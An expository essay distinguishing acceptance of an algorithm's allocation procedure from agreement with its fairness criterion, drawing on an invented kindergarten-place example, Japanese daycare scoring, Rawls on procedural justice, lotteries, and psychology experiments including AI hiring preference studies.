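# Accepting an algorithm's procedure versus agreeing with its fairness criterion

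## What is the difference between accepting a procedure and agreeing with its criterion?

Algorithms now help decide who gets scarce goods such as organs, jobs and school places. Procedural acceptance means going along with such a decision because of how it was reached, with the same treatment for everyone and no favors, whatever one thinks of the rule behind it. Criterion agreement means judging that the rule is the right one for the case, whoever applies it. The two often occur together, and in ordinary speech the word "fair" covers both, but a person can have either without the other.

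### Three hundred families and one hundred places

An invented city has 100 kindergarten places and 300 families who want one. Each family reports how many hours a week its parents work for pay. The city checks the figures with employers, and a program adds up each family's hours, ranks the families from most to fewest and gives places to the top 100. If families tie for the last place, the program draws lots. This year the cutoff is 62 hours, so a family with 58 hours gets a refusal letter.

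Japanese municipalities run daycare admissions in much this way. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (Kamada, Kojima and Matsushita, 2025) gives an example from Bunkyo Ward in Tokyo, where a parent in full-time work gives a child 10 points, a parent who works four to six hours a day on three days a week gives 6, and an unemployed parent gives 5. The child with the most points gets the family's first choice of daycare, the next child gets the family's favorite of those left, and so on. The ward breaks ties by working through 22 further criteria, such as how long the parents have lived there. *Daycare Matching with Siblings* (Kuno, Moriwaki and Takenami, 2026) reports that Koriyama, a city in northeastern Japan, handles roughly 1,400 applications a year with a similar points system. Since 2025 a program from the company CyberAgent has computed the placements there.

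A family that receives a refusal letter might object to any of four things. The first is the criterion, the rule for who should get what. In the invented city, longer working hours give a stronger claim, but a city could instead choose equal shares, need, merit or seniority. The second is how the city applies its criterion, including whether it counts everyone's hours alike, whether an official can slip a friend onto the list, and whether parents get a hearing and can appeal. The third is the allocator, meaning the person, institution or algorithm that decides. "Procedure" covers both the second and the third. The fourth is the outcome, which for this family was getting nothing. Researchers use the term "outcome favorability", which means only whether the decision went the respondent's way.

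Changing one of these at a time shows how they differ. If a clerk does the same sums on paper, the allocator changes, but the criterion and all 300 results stay the same. If the council tells the program to sort by lowest income, the same allocator applies a new criterion. Abolishing appeals changes how the city applies the criterion and may not change any result. If an employer corrects the refused family's figure from 58 hours to 63, that family's result changes even though the system stays the same.

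Procedural fairness is the perceived fairness of how the allocator reached the decision, and distributive fairness is the perceived fairness of who ended up with what. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) similarly distinguishes process from outcomes in machine learning, and adds that most of the field's proposed fairness metrics deal only with outcomes. It also cites Xiang and Raji's complaint that computer scientists use "procedural fairness" more narrowly than lawyers, who would also examine the governing rules. It is therefore open to dispute whether the criterion counts as part of the procedure.

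Distributive fairness concerns the actual list of winners, but it is easily confused with outcome favorability and agreement with the criterion. A family that was refused can still find the list fair. So can a mother who thinks income should decide, if places go to the parents who work the longest hours and those happen to be the poorest parents in her city. A father who favors working hours as the criterion may still think the list is a disgrace because a dozen families inflated their figures. People also rate the same outcome as fairer when they have seen the procedure as fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. Their answers about the list may therefore partly reflect their opinion of the procedure.

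Crossing the two attitudes gives four positions. Every family quoted here missed a place, so a lucky result explains none of the answers.

| | Agrees that working hours should decide | Thinks something else should decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the procedure** | "Other parents work longer than we do, and the city checked everybody's hours the same way." | "I would have put the poorest families first. But nobody jumped the queue, so we'll leave it." |
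| **Does not accept the procedure** | "Hours are the right test. I just don't believe the councillor's sister works sixty-five of them." | "It's the wrong test, and nobody will tell us how they counted ours. We're appealing." |

The family that would have put the poorest first but still leaves the matter alone accepts the procedure without agreeing with its criterion. The family with doubts about the councillor's sister shares the city's view of who deserves a place but doesn't accept the procedure, and it will probably make more trouble for the city. Silence alone isn't enough to place a family in the table, since some parents are resigned to the result and don't appeal because they don't have the three evenings it takes.

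Agreement also requires more knowledge than acceptance does. Kuno and colleagues note that Koriyama publishes its detailed scoring rules on the municipal website but not in the guide for applicants. A parent who has read only the guide can accept the city's decision but probably can't agree with the weights used to make it.

### Fair application of a bad rule, and the reverse

Impartiality here means giving no one special treatment on grounds outside the criterion. The philosopher Brad Hooker writes in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions that the rule marks as relevant. An employer who rewards productivity treats workers unequally but impartially, as long as the rewards depend on productivity and not on which workers the employer likes.

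On this definition impartiality tells us nothing about the quality of the rule. The invented city adds up the hours of all the parents in a household. A couple who each work 31 hours reach 62 and get a place. A lone mother who works 40 hours has a total of 40 and does not come close, although nobody is at home in her household during the working day. The program makes no exceptions and no slips, and it treats every lone parent in the city identically. What is wrong lies in the rule. (Bunkyo Ward's points avoid this result: in the example that Kamada and colleagues give, a single parent gets 13 points where a second parent would stand, 3 more than a second full-time job brings.)

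The program achieves what Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls formal justice, which is the impartial and consistent administration of rules, whatever their content. Rawls sees no contradiction in a slave or caste society that administers its rules evenly. He still gives formal justice some value under bad rules, since people at least know what the rules demand of them and can try to protect themselves. Hooker argues that no application of a terrible rule is appropriate, and that an impartial one may on balance do more harm than a partial one. Some philosophers deny that formal justice is a separate virtue. *The concept of formal justice* argues that once we take the substantive principles of justice seriously, no conceptual room remains for it. That may be right about justice, but it would be wrong about people's attitudes, because a parent can think the rule mistaken and still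 be glad that the city made no exceptions to it.

An old argument, which Rawls connects with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, would bring the two closer together. It holds that grossly unjust institutions are rarely run impartially, because officials who despise other people's rights won't let scruples about the rule of law stop them. If so, even-handed administration would be some evidence of decent rules. Rawls calls the idea plausible but leaves it open. Whatever its merits for human officials, it loses most of its force for a sorting program. The argument depends on the character of the people who administer the rule, and the program sorts a just column of numbers and an unjust one in the same way. A parent therefore has little reason to infer that the rule is decent from the fact that the program treats everyone alike.

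The opposite and more familiar failure is the corrupt application of a sound criterion. Suppose that hours, properly counted, are the right criterion, and an official records 65 hours for a councillor's sister who works 50. Favoritism can also occur without a false entry. Hooker imagines a man, Ivan, who must reward people in proportion to their contribution. "Contribution" is vague, and Ivan always interprets it in the way that favors the strong over the clever, because he likes strong people better. Each interpretation is defensible, but he still does not apply the rule impartially. In the kindergarten case, an official has similar discretion over whether on-call time or a long commute counts as work. A program that settles such questions once, in advance, removes that discretion in individual cases.

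Applying rules impartially does not stop anyone from choosing rules that favor them. Another of Hooker's characters, Stephan, campaigns for a code of rules because it will benefit his own group, and then applies it with complete impartiality. A council of two-career couples could likewise choose the sum of parental hours as its criterion because it benefits them. If a program then applied that criterion without error, parents who checked every record would find no favoritism in how it was applied.

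### The lottery

Now suppose the city stops using hours and draws 100 names out of 300 instead, giving each family a one in three chance. This rule is completely impartial because it makes no distinctions between families and ranks nobody's claim above anybody else's.

A draw has a criterion too, because it treats all claims as equal, and sometimes they are not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), a parent tosses a coin to decide which of two sons inherits an heirloom, having already promised it to one of them. The toss is impartial, but most people would call it wrong. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, calls a lottery fair if it gives each side an equal chance, and just if it is the appropriate way to resolve the conflict. Tossing a fair coin between two people with very unequal claims is therefore fair but may not be just.

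After Brighton and Hove, in England, provoked an outcry by allocating school places by lot, Saunders wrote a limited defense of the practice. He argues that lotteries should only break ties between equal claims because, unlike selection by a criterion, they don't measure how strong claims are. He opposes using distance from the school instead, because families with money can buy houses near good schools. The rule therefore favors some children on irrelevant grounds, even though distance looks neutral and officials can apply it without favoritism.

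The political theorist Peter Stone explains the appeal of lotteries by their "sanitizing effect", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of his book. A draw prevents bad reasons from influencing the decision, but it also excludes good ones, so a lottery is worth using where the bad reasons it blocks outweigh the good ones it loses. For the city, the bad reasons might be friendship with a councillor, and the good ones might include the lone mother's 40 hours.

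There is ground between the draw and the strict ranking. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, take over the philosopher John Broome's idea that people have claims to a good, which differ in strength and do not vanish when someone else's claim is stronger. Fairness then asks for two things: a stronger claim should bring a better chance, and it should not wipe out a weaker one. A plain lottery fails the first test because it gives everyone the same chance. A ranking fails the second, since it leaves all who miss the cutoff with no chance whatever. Jain and colleagues propose to draw the winners one at a time, giving each remaining person a probability of

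*claim of that person ÷ sum of the claims of everyone not yet drawn.*

If hours measure the strength of a family's claim, the family with 58 hours is about 94 percent as likely to be picked as the family with 62 in any draw that includes both. Under the ranking, a difference of four hours a week guarantees that the family with 62 gets a place and the family with 58 does not.

Each of these methods also gives the city something different to tell the losers. Spiekermann (2021) argues that a lottery gives the loser a reason to accept the result only if the chances were equal beforehand and the draw could easily have gone the other way. An honest draw of names can meet both conditions, and the reason it supplies does not depend on any view about who deserves a kindergarten place. After a ranking, the city has to tell the family with 58 hours that other families had a stronger claim, which is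 a reason only for people who already accept that hours make a claim stronger. The city can still truthfully tell anyone else that its procedure treated all families alike.

### When does a fair procedure make the result fair?

How far such an answer can go depends on a distinction that Rawls drew between three kinds of procedural justice.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake among several people, assuming that an equal division is fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the cutter wants as large a piece as possible, the slices come out equal. This is perfect procedural justice because the criterion for a fair division is independent of the procedure and prior to it, and the procedure is sure to satisfy that criterion. Rawls thinks this combination is rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

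A criminal trial has an independent criterion for the right outcome, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offense. No set of legal rules always achieves this, so an innocent person may go to prison even when everyone in the courtroom acts properly. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice.

Pure procedural justice has no independent criterion for a fair outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it turns out to be. People must actually carry out the procedure, because almost any distribution could have come from some series of fair bets, and that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

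Following the procedure settles the matter only in this last case, because a gambler who lost fairly has no separate standard by which to dispute the result. He could complain that somebody cheated or that he had no real choice about playing, but those are complaints about the procedure and its background. An innocent person who is convicted can point to the facts of the crime. Someone who has not eaten for two days can object to equal shares of the cake and say that the hungriest should get the most. Cutting the cake correctly does not answer that objection, because it only produces the equal shares that this person disputes. In both of these cases, following the procedure perfectly does not answer objections to the criterion.

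The kindergarten program has elements of all three kinds of procedural justice. Judged by the written rule, it is about as close to perfect procedural justice as an institution can get, since a computer can sort 300 numbers without error. But the city presumably wrote the rule for a purpose, such as giving places to children whose parents cannot look after them in the daytime. Judged by that purpose, the program is more like a trial. A nurse who works 30 hours of shifts may need a place more than a consultant who works 45 hours at home, but a correct sort will still put the consultant first. Only the lottery among families tied for the last place looks like pure procedural justice, and only because the criterion does not distinguish between them.

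Systems that predict people's claims from data, instead of adding up declared hours, resemble the trial even more closely. Jain and colleagues list the sources of error: the recorded features may carry little information about a person's claim, the training data may contain few similar people, and equally accurate models may give different predictions for the same person.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have taken Rawls in different directions. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) treats automated decision-making as a small-scale social institution and draws on pure procedural justice. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) uses the perfect and imperfect kinds and expressly sets the pure kind aside. The second approach seems closer to Rawls's text when the task is allocating places. Rawls meant pure procedural justice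 for the shares that arise within a just system of institutions over time. He contrasted it with allocative justice, which divides a given stock of goods among definite people whose desires and needs are known. Dividing a hundred places among three hundred applications looks much like allocative justice. The match is not exact, because Rawls also supposes that the people concerned have no cooperative ties or prior claims, whereas these parents may have paid taxes for the kindergartens. Still, several standards are clearly available for judging the list. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three that real institutions use: favoring those who are worst off now, those who will be best off afterwards, or those who will gain most. It holds that none of them is best in every situation.

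*Measuring the right thing* (2025) keeps procedures and outcomes conceptually separate because Rawls's account is controversial. On a Rawlsian view that ties the two together, it might be enough to measure whether a system produces the right kind of outcomes often enough. A plainer reason to separate them is that this suggestion fits the cake and the trial, where we choose a procedure for what it delivers, but not the bets, where there is nothing to measure except the procedure.

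A city might hope to apply pure procedural justice earlier, by using a fair procedure to choose the criterion. Rawls attempts something like this for the principles of justice. In the section on the veil of ignorance, reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), he imagines people who must agree on principles without knowing their own place in society, so that whatever they agree on will be just. An assembly of parents could vote on whether to use hours worked, income or a draw, but each parent would already know how many hours they work. Their vote might be a good reason to go along with the criterion, but it would lack the ignorance of one's own position that, for Rawls, makes the result just.

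The difference matters to the city when it changes the program or the rule. Suppose that most families who are refused a place don't complain because they trust the program to treat everyone alike. If the council replaces it with a committee of officials who apply the same rule, that acceptance may disappear, even though every place goes to the same child. Suppose instead that they don't complain because they believe long hours should count. Then they may tolerate the committee but object if the city keeps the old software and starts ranking by income. Koriyama has changed both its matching program and its points, and it changed the points to make it easier for siblings to get places together. In the simulation by Kuno and colleagues, the change in points benefited families who applied for several children at once by the equivalent of about 1.2 kilometers of commuting, and left families applying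 for a child without siblings worse off by about 90 meters. The study did not measure parents' opinions, but a parent of an only child who had agreed with the old points had a reason to object to the new ones that did not apply to the software.

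## Why do people accept decisions they disagree with?

Since the 1970s, social psychologists have gathered evidence that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarizes this research as showing that people often regard a decision as legitimate, even when it goes against their interests, if those affected had a say and the decision-makers were unbiased and respectful.

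People can dislike a decision for reasons other than self-interest. The family with 58 hours may dislike its refusal because it wanted the place, because it thinks the city miscounted, or because it thinks places should be allocated by income. Most of the experiments study people who got less than they wanted, and far fewer study people who think the allocator used the wrong criterion. James Gibson's experiments on policies that respondents oppose come closest. The explanations below may therefore not all apply to people who reject the criterion, so it is important to check which ones do.

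### Control, and a say that comes too late

In the studies behind their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared adversarial trials, in which each side presents its own evidence, with inquisitorial ones, in which an investigator for the court presents it. Disputants tended to find the adversarial trial fairer and to be more satisfied with the verdict, even when they lost. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, gives their explanation that a procedure seems fair to disputants who have process control, meaning that they can voice their concerns in an effort to influence the outcome. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* notes that Thibaut and Walker distinguished this from decision control, the power to settle the outcome oneself. A parent who can explain to the city why her on-call nights should count has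 process control, but she would have decision control only if she could write the list herself.

On this account, people want a say because it helps them get what they are due. A parent who loses this year can still accept the procedure if she expects it to serve her well enough over many decisions. If so, people should place no value on a say that cannot change anything.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested that implication in 1990. They asked students to draw up class schedules, with a goal for how many to produce. The experimenter asked some students for their views before setting the goal. Others heard the goal first and gave their views when it was too late to change it, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, which fits Thibaut and Walker. But those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who had no say. The students' sense of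 control explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

More recently, *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* (2025) supports the same conclusion with 11 studies of 5,925 participants. Each participant competed with another person for a good or bad outcome, and the researchers varied which of the two called heads or tails and flipped the coin. When the opponent had flipped, participants who lost found the process less fair, were less pleased with the outcome and liked the opponent less, even though flipping the coin gives nobody influence over a random result. Some losers may have suspected a trick, but the studies used virtual coins as well as physical ones. If a city draws lots, people can therefore accept one draw less readily than another that is equally impartial.

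Giving people a say can also do harm. Folger and colleagues reported in 1979 that people who had been able to speak, got a poor result and then heard a peer call it unfair could end up more resentful than people who had never spoken. A city takes that risk when it invites 300 families to comment on a list it has already printed.

### Leventhal's six rules

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal considered allocation in general, not just disputes, and proposed six rules by which people judge a procedure. *The Effects of Organizational Justice on Positive Organizational Behavior* lists the requirements of these rules, and the kindergarten city can illustrate each one.

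| Rule | What it requires | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for everyone, and over time | The program counts every parent's hours in the same way, this year and next |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or prejudice in the decision | An official whose niece has applied stays away from the files |
| Accuracy | Correct information | The city checks hours with employers |
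| Correctability | A way to reverse mistakes | An appeal can turn 58 hours into 63 |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of all who are affected | Lone parents help to design the system |
| Ethicality | Respect for prevailing moral standards | The city does not read parents' messages to check their hours |

A city can satisfy consistency, bias suppression, accuracy and correctability under almost any criterion, since it can sort by income as evenly as by hours. Representativeness and ethicality are harder to separate from the criterion. A lone mother could say that a rule which adds up two parents' hours neglects the concerns of people like her, and a father could find it immoral to place a consultant's child ahead of a nurse's. Both parents object to the rule about who gets what, but by Leventhal's standards they would also think less of the procedure. Leventhal also counted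 setting the ground rules as part of a procedure, along with steps such as choosing the decision-makers, gathering information and hearing appeals. The workplace justice questionnaires that researchers later based on these theories have the same ambiguity.

### Standing in the group

In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler offered an explanation for the effect of being heard after a decision has been made. They proposed that people care about their position in the groups they belong to, and judge that position by how an authority treats them. An experimenter who asks for a student's opinion after setting the goal gives the student no influence, but does treat the opinion as worth hearing. In a 1992 article, Tyler and Lind named three things people look for: neutrality, signs that the authority means well, and respectful treatment that recognizes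 them as full members of the group.

This account explains better than the control account why someone who rejects the criterion might accept the decision. A father who thinks income should decide may expect to lose every year as long as the city counts hours, so he has no long-run gain to look forward to. He can still conclude from a proper hearing and a courteous letter that the city regards his family as equal to any other. His acceptance would then depend on his tie to the city and should be weaker if that tie is weak. Huo, Smith, Tyler and Lind (1996) found this pattern among employees in conflict with their supervisors. How the supervisor had treated them mattered most to employees who identified with the organization, while those who identified mainly with a subgroup paid more attention to their own outcomes.

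A review by Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) calls these two explanations the instrumental and relational models, and describes a third, the moral virtues model. In this model, people care about fairness because they think it is right, whether or not they gain goods or status from it. Such people may well value an even-handed city, but they are also the most likely to mind if its rule is wrong.

### When people do not know what others received

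The family with 58 hours knows it didn't get a place, but it probably doesn't know how many hours the other 299 families work, so it cannot easily tell whether its refusal was fair. Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos developed with colleagues, offers an explanation of the fair process effect. According to the theory, people who submit to an authority risk exploitation and want to know whether to trust it. They seldom have the information to judge an outcome directly, so they rely on what they do know, often the procedure.

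It also implies that the effect should shrink once people can compare outcomes. *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know the outcome of others?* (Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) reports two experiments that tested this. One used a written scenario. In the other, participants did a task alongside another person, and the experimenter then divided lottery tickets between the two. Some participants could give an opinion about the division beforehand, and others learned that they would not be asked. Every participant received the same number of tickets, then learned that the other person had received more, fewer or the same number, or learned nothing about the other's share. Crossing the two procedures with the four kinds of knowledge gave eight conditions.

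Participants who did not know the other person's share judged their own tickets fairer, and were more satisfied with them, if they had had a say. For those who did know, the ratings depended mostly on how the two shares compared, and having had a say made little difference. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Outcomes by Means of the Fair Process Effect*, van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998) again found that the procedure mattered less when people could compare their outcome with someone else's.

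The order in which people learn the facts also matters. In *Procedural and Distributive Justice*, van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1997) varied whether a procedure was accurate, whether the outcome was favorable, and which of these participants learned first. In both a scenario experiment and a laboratory experiment, whatever participants learned first had more influence on their judgments of fairness. A parent who reads the city's refusal before reading about its careful checks will probably give those checks less weight than if they had come first.

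Two further findings fit the idea that people look to procedures when they are unsure whom to trust. In *Justice and the human alarm system*, Van den Bos, Ham and colleagues (2008) describe earlier studies in which people judged fair and unfair events more extremely after being reminded of their personal uncertainties. Their own experiments produced similar results merely by showing participants an exclamation point beforehand, or by interviewing people near a flashing warning light. In three studies of trust in the authority itself, Bianchi, Brockner, Van den Bos and colleagues found that people responded most strongly to treatment they had not expected. Those who trusted the authority reacted especially badly when a poor outcome came with a poor procedure, while those who distrusted it reacted especially well when both were good.

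If fairness heuristic theory is right, people who seem to accept a decision despite disagreeing with it often do so largely because they lack information. A refused family that has not seen the list assumes it is reasonable because the procedure was orderly, without having weighed hours against income and decided to put up with hours. If the city published the list, the family would have the comparison that participants in the lottery experiment had, and its opinion of the procedure might then protect the city much less.

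### When people think the outcome is morally wrong

The psychologist Linda Skitka has argued that procedures also lose their influence when people hold a moral conviction about the outcome, meaning they believe it is right or wrong in itself and not just a matter of taste or advantage. Skitka and Houston (2001) had participants read about a murder defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante. When the defendant was clearly guilty, participants judged the death about equally fair either way. The trial affected their judgment only when guilt was uncertain. Much as fairness heuristic theory would suggest, participants seem to have relied on the trial when they didn't know the right answer, but it added little when they believed they did.

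Skitka and Mullen (2002) studied a real dispute over whether Elián González, a six-year-old found at sea off Florida, should stay with relatives in Miami or return to his father in Cuba. They surveyed a national sample of Americans before federal agents seized the boy, after the raid, and again after he returned to Cuba. Respondents' moral convictions about where he belonged predicted their later judgments of the outcome's fairness much better than their earlier opinions of the procedure's fairness did.

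Napier and Tyler (2008) reanalyzed data from this research and concluded that procedural fairness still mattered to people with strong moral convictions: those who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept a result they opposed. Skitka and Mullen replied that moral convictions often override procedural fairness. Someone who is furious about a result may judge the procedure unfair in hindsight, so a rating taken afterwards can correlate with acceptance even if the procedure influenced neither. Ratings taken beforehand avoid this problem, which is a reason to give the first two waves of the Elián survey more weight. Still, "override" seems too strong as a general description. The evidence supports a large reduction in the effect of procedures among people with firm convictions, but some effect may remain.

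Applied to criteria, the argument suggests that how a person regards the disagreement matters. A parent who would have given siblings two extra points instead of one probably sees this as a detail on which a city may reasonably differ, and a fair procedure can do much to help that parent accept the decision. A parent who thinks it wicked to give poor children the lowest priority is in the same position as Skitka's respondents. Lotteries provide some direct evidence of this. *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions When Judging the Fairness of Inequality*, which also reviews research on adults, notes several studies in which adults rejected random allocation of scarce medical resources. Because a lottery cannot favor anyone, they were apparently rejecting its criterion, that all patients have an equal claim.

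### How much do procedures matter beside outcomes?

*Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* reports research suggesting that a fair process may influence people's overall judgment of fairness more than the outcome does. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about acceptance in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. They varied both the procedure and the decision in a large number of vignette and field experiments. Fairer procedures raised perceived fairness, and people who perceived more fairness were more willing to accept the decision, as the older research would predict. But whether the outcome favored them was by far the strongest influence on acceptance. The researchers concluded that a democratic government can gain little acceptance for its policies by changing how it makes them.

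These results contradict only some of the older work. Lind and Tyler concluded that procedures affect attitudes to authorities and institutions more than attitudes to a particular result. Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw (1985), for example, found that distributive fairness explained almost twice as much of the variation in people's satisfaction with outcomes as procedural fairness did. A family could therefore resent the city's refusal letter and still support the city.

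Allocators of scarce goods also have a practical reason to care about procedure. The city has 100 kindergarten places and will refuse 200 families under any criterion, so it cannot increase acceptance by giving more families what they want. A procedure that makes those 200 even slightly more willing to accept the decision may be worthwhile, and it may be the only way to increase acceptance without building another kindergarten.

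When a government decides on a policy, a "favorable" decision usually means the one the respondent preferred. People prefer policies both because they gain from them and because they think them right, so a strong effect of favorability could include a good deal of criterion agreement. Personal gain and criterion agreement are easier to tell apart in the kindergarten case, since a two-career couple may get a place under a rule they think is outrageous.

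Losing can be harder under a fair procedure because it leaves people with less to blame but themselves. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of Dutch criminal cases, explains that an unfair procedure can protect self-esteem by providing an outside cause for the loss, which may weaken or reverse the fair process effect. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) tested a related idea by having participants experience a fair or an unfair procedure in a legal setting. Those who experienced the fair one trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The gain in trust was clear among participants who did not much blame outside causes for their result, but smaller and not statistically significant among those who did.

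### Do people want fair procedures only because they prevent mistakes?

A fair procedure usually makes fewer mistakes than an unfair one, so it is hard to tell whether people value the procedure or its accuracy. The control account gives reasons to expect that people will value an appeal more when there are more errors to reverse. On the group-standing account, people can value an appeal just as much when errors are rare, because the right to be heard shows respect either way. To compare these predictions, researchers have to vary procedure and accuracy independently.

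In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would prefer to have evaluate them. In this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, researchers describe each option by several attributes and set the level of each attribute at random, so that they can estimate how much each one affects the choice on average.

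The systems varied in six attributes. One was the AI's role. It decided alone, screened applicants for a human who decided among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. Another was the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, which was 10, 20 or 30 percent. The other four attributes were each present or absent: a meaningful explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), human re-review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent bias audit.

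Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by 28.5 percentage points. Involving a human in either of the two ways raised it by 27.2 points compared with an AI that decided alone. The difference between the 28.5-point and 27.2-point effects was too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining features all raised it too, but by less.

| Feature | Average effect on the probability of choice | Change in that effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (90% confidence interval) |
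|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | +0.272 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025) |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 (−0.020 to +0.022) |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 (−0.016 to +0.026) |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 (−0.011 to +0.030) |
| Bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 (−0.009 to +0.032) |

The right-hand column shows whether each change was negligible. A study may find no statistically significant change only because it was too small to detect one, so Wang and colleagues decided in advance to call a change negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within plus or minus 0.05. Appeal, the opt-out and the audit passed this test, as did explanation, which the researchers analyzed separately. None of the four became noticeably more valuable as the system made more mistakes.

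Appeal is the most informative of these because its purpose is to correct mistakes. If respondents cared only about errors, they should value appeal more when the system makes more of them. As a rough calculation, if cutting errors by 20 points is worth 0.285, each point is worth about 0.014. Appeal's average value of 0.156 would then make sense if respondents expected appeals to overturn about 55 percent of wrongful rejections. At that rate, appeal should be worth only about 0.08 when the system wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants, and about 0.23 when it wrongly rejects 30 percent. But its estimated value was already 0.150 at the lowest error rate and barely changed at higher ones.

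The advantage of human involvement over an AI that decided alone was 0.285 at a 10 percent error rate, 0.289 at 20 percent and 0.239 at 30 percent. The interval for the change extends beyond the band, so the study cannot call the change negligible. The estimated fall also does not support the error-correction account, which predicts a rise. Wang and colleagues decline to conclude that people value a human less when errors are common, because the result depends on the scale. The reported averages imply that, at a 10 percent error rate, respondents chose about 45 percent of the systems in which the AI decided alone and 74 percent of those with a human. At a 30 percent error rate, the figures are about 20 and 44 percent. The gap in percentage points is smaller at the higher error rate, but involving a human roughly triples the odds that a system is chosen in both cases, and the change was not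 statistically significant in the analysis based on odds.

Another comparison is hard to explain if respondents cared only about errors. They preferred, by 0.030, a human who decides after seeing AI suggestions to one who sees only the applicants that passed an AI screen. Only the first human can notice a good applicant the AI would have rejected, yet the preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common.

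So the experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the view that people want procedures only to catch mistakes. It is weaker evidence that people value procedures for their own sake. Wang and colleagues point out that respondents might trust appeals less as the error rate rises, or might take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. A simpler possibility is that respondents comparing two columns of six features just counted the attractive ones, and so gave an appeal the same weight at every error rate, whatever their reason for liking appeals. The choices were also hypothetical, appeals took no time or effort, and respondents could not reject both systems.

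The survey also asked about AI hiring in general, and the answers show why going along with a system is poor evidence of accepting it. On a five-point scale, respondents' intention to apply to employers who use AI averaged 3.24, while their belief that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85. About 8 percent doubted that right but intended to apply anyway. People need jobs, and some will submit to a procedure they consider illegitimate.

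Wang and colleagues separated procedure from accuracy but did not vary the criterion. Every system wrongly rejected some share of "qualified applicants", and none of the six attributes specified what made an applicant qualified. Respondents who thought that employers overrate degrees, or that the long-term unemployed should come first, could not choose a system with a different rule. Lowering the error rate would not have addressed their objection either, because an error here means a departure from the employer's standard, and a system with no errors would apply that standard to everyone.

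## Does a machine's apparent impartiality win acceptance?

The job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment strongly preferred hiring systems that involved a human. This casts doubt on the common hope that people will accept an algorithm's decisions more readily because a program has no friends to favor. Someone can believe that a machine is more impartial than a person and still not want the machine to decide.

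### More impartial but less popular

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked about 120 people to imagine that they had applied for jobs at two companies. Both companies considered qualifications, experience and skills, and tried to judge how well the applicant would perform and fit in. An experienced HR manager decided by personal judgment at one company, while an AI program decided using large amounts of data at the other. Participants rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI). The average rating was 4.18, but 76.7 percent of participants wanted the manager to decide about them.

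This may be because they thought, on average, that the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One participant explained that a machine would not take their charm into account. Among those who preferred the AI, 93 percent gave its lack of bias as a reason. Both groups may well have agreed that the machine was harder to sway but disagreed about whether that was good for them. An applicant who relies on charm wants some partiality, unless charm is a qualification for the job, as it is in sales.

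In a second study, Claudy and colleagues had 369 participants choose between a human and a program for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. The human was biased toward people with certain demographic characteristics. Some participants learned that they had these characteristics, some that they lacked them, and some that they could not know whether they had them. When the bias would help them, 63 percent chose the human, compared with 19 percent when it would hurt them. Among those who could not tell, 37 percent chose the human, so most chose the program.

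The change from 63 to 19 percent mainly shows that people can tell which option suits them. Participants were asked which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to secure the job, the loan or the place. Those who did not know the direction of the bias had less opportunity to pursue their own advantage, so their preference for the program is better evidence that people value impartiality.

Even that evidence is ambiguous, because the program also applied a different criterion. The admissions officer wanted the best students who also fitted certain categories of race, gender, age or social class, while the program used only academic qualifications. Participants who chose the program may have wanted an allocator without favorites, or may have believed that academic merit should decide. Those who thought universities should give extra weight to a poor background had no allocator that did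 so openly and evenly. To tell these motives apart, the study would also have needed an officer who went strictly by academic results and a program instructed to weigh social class.

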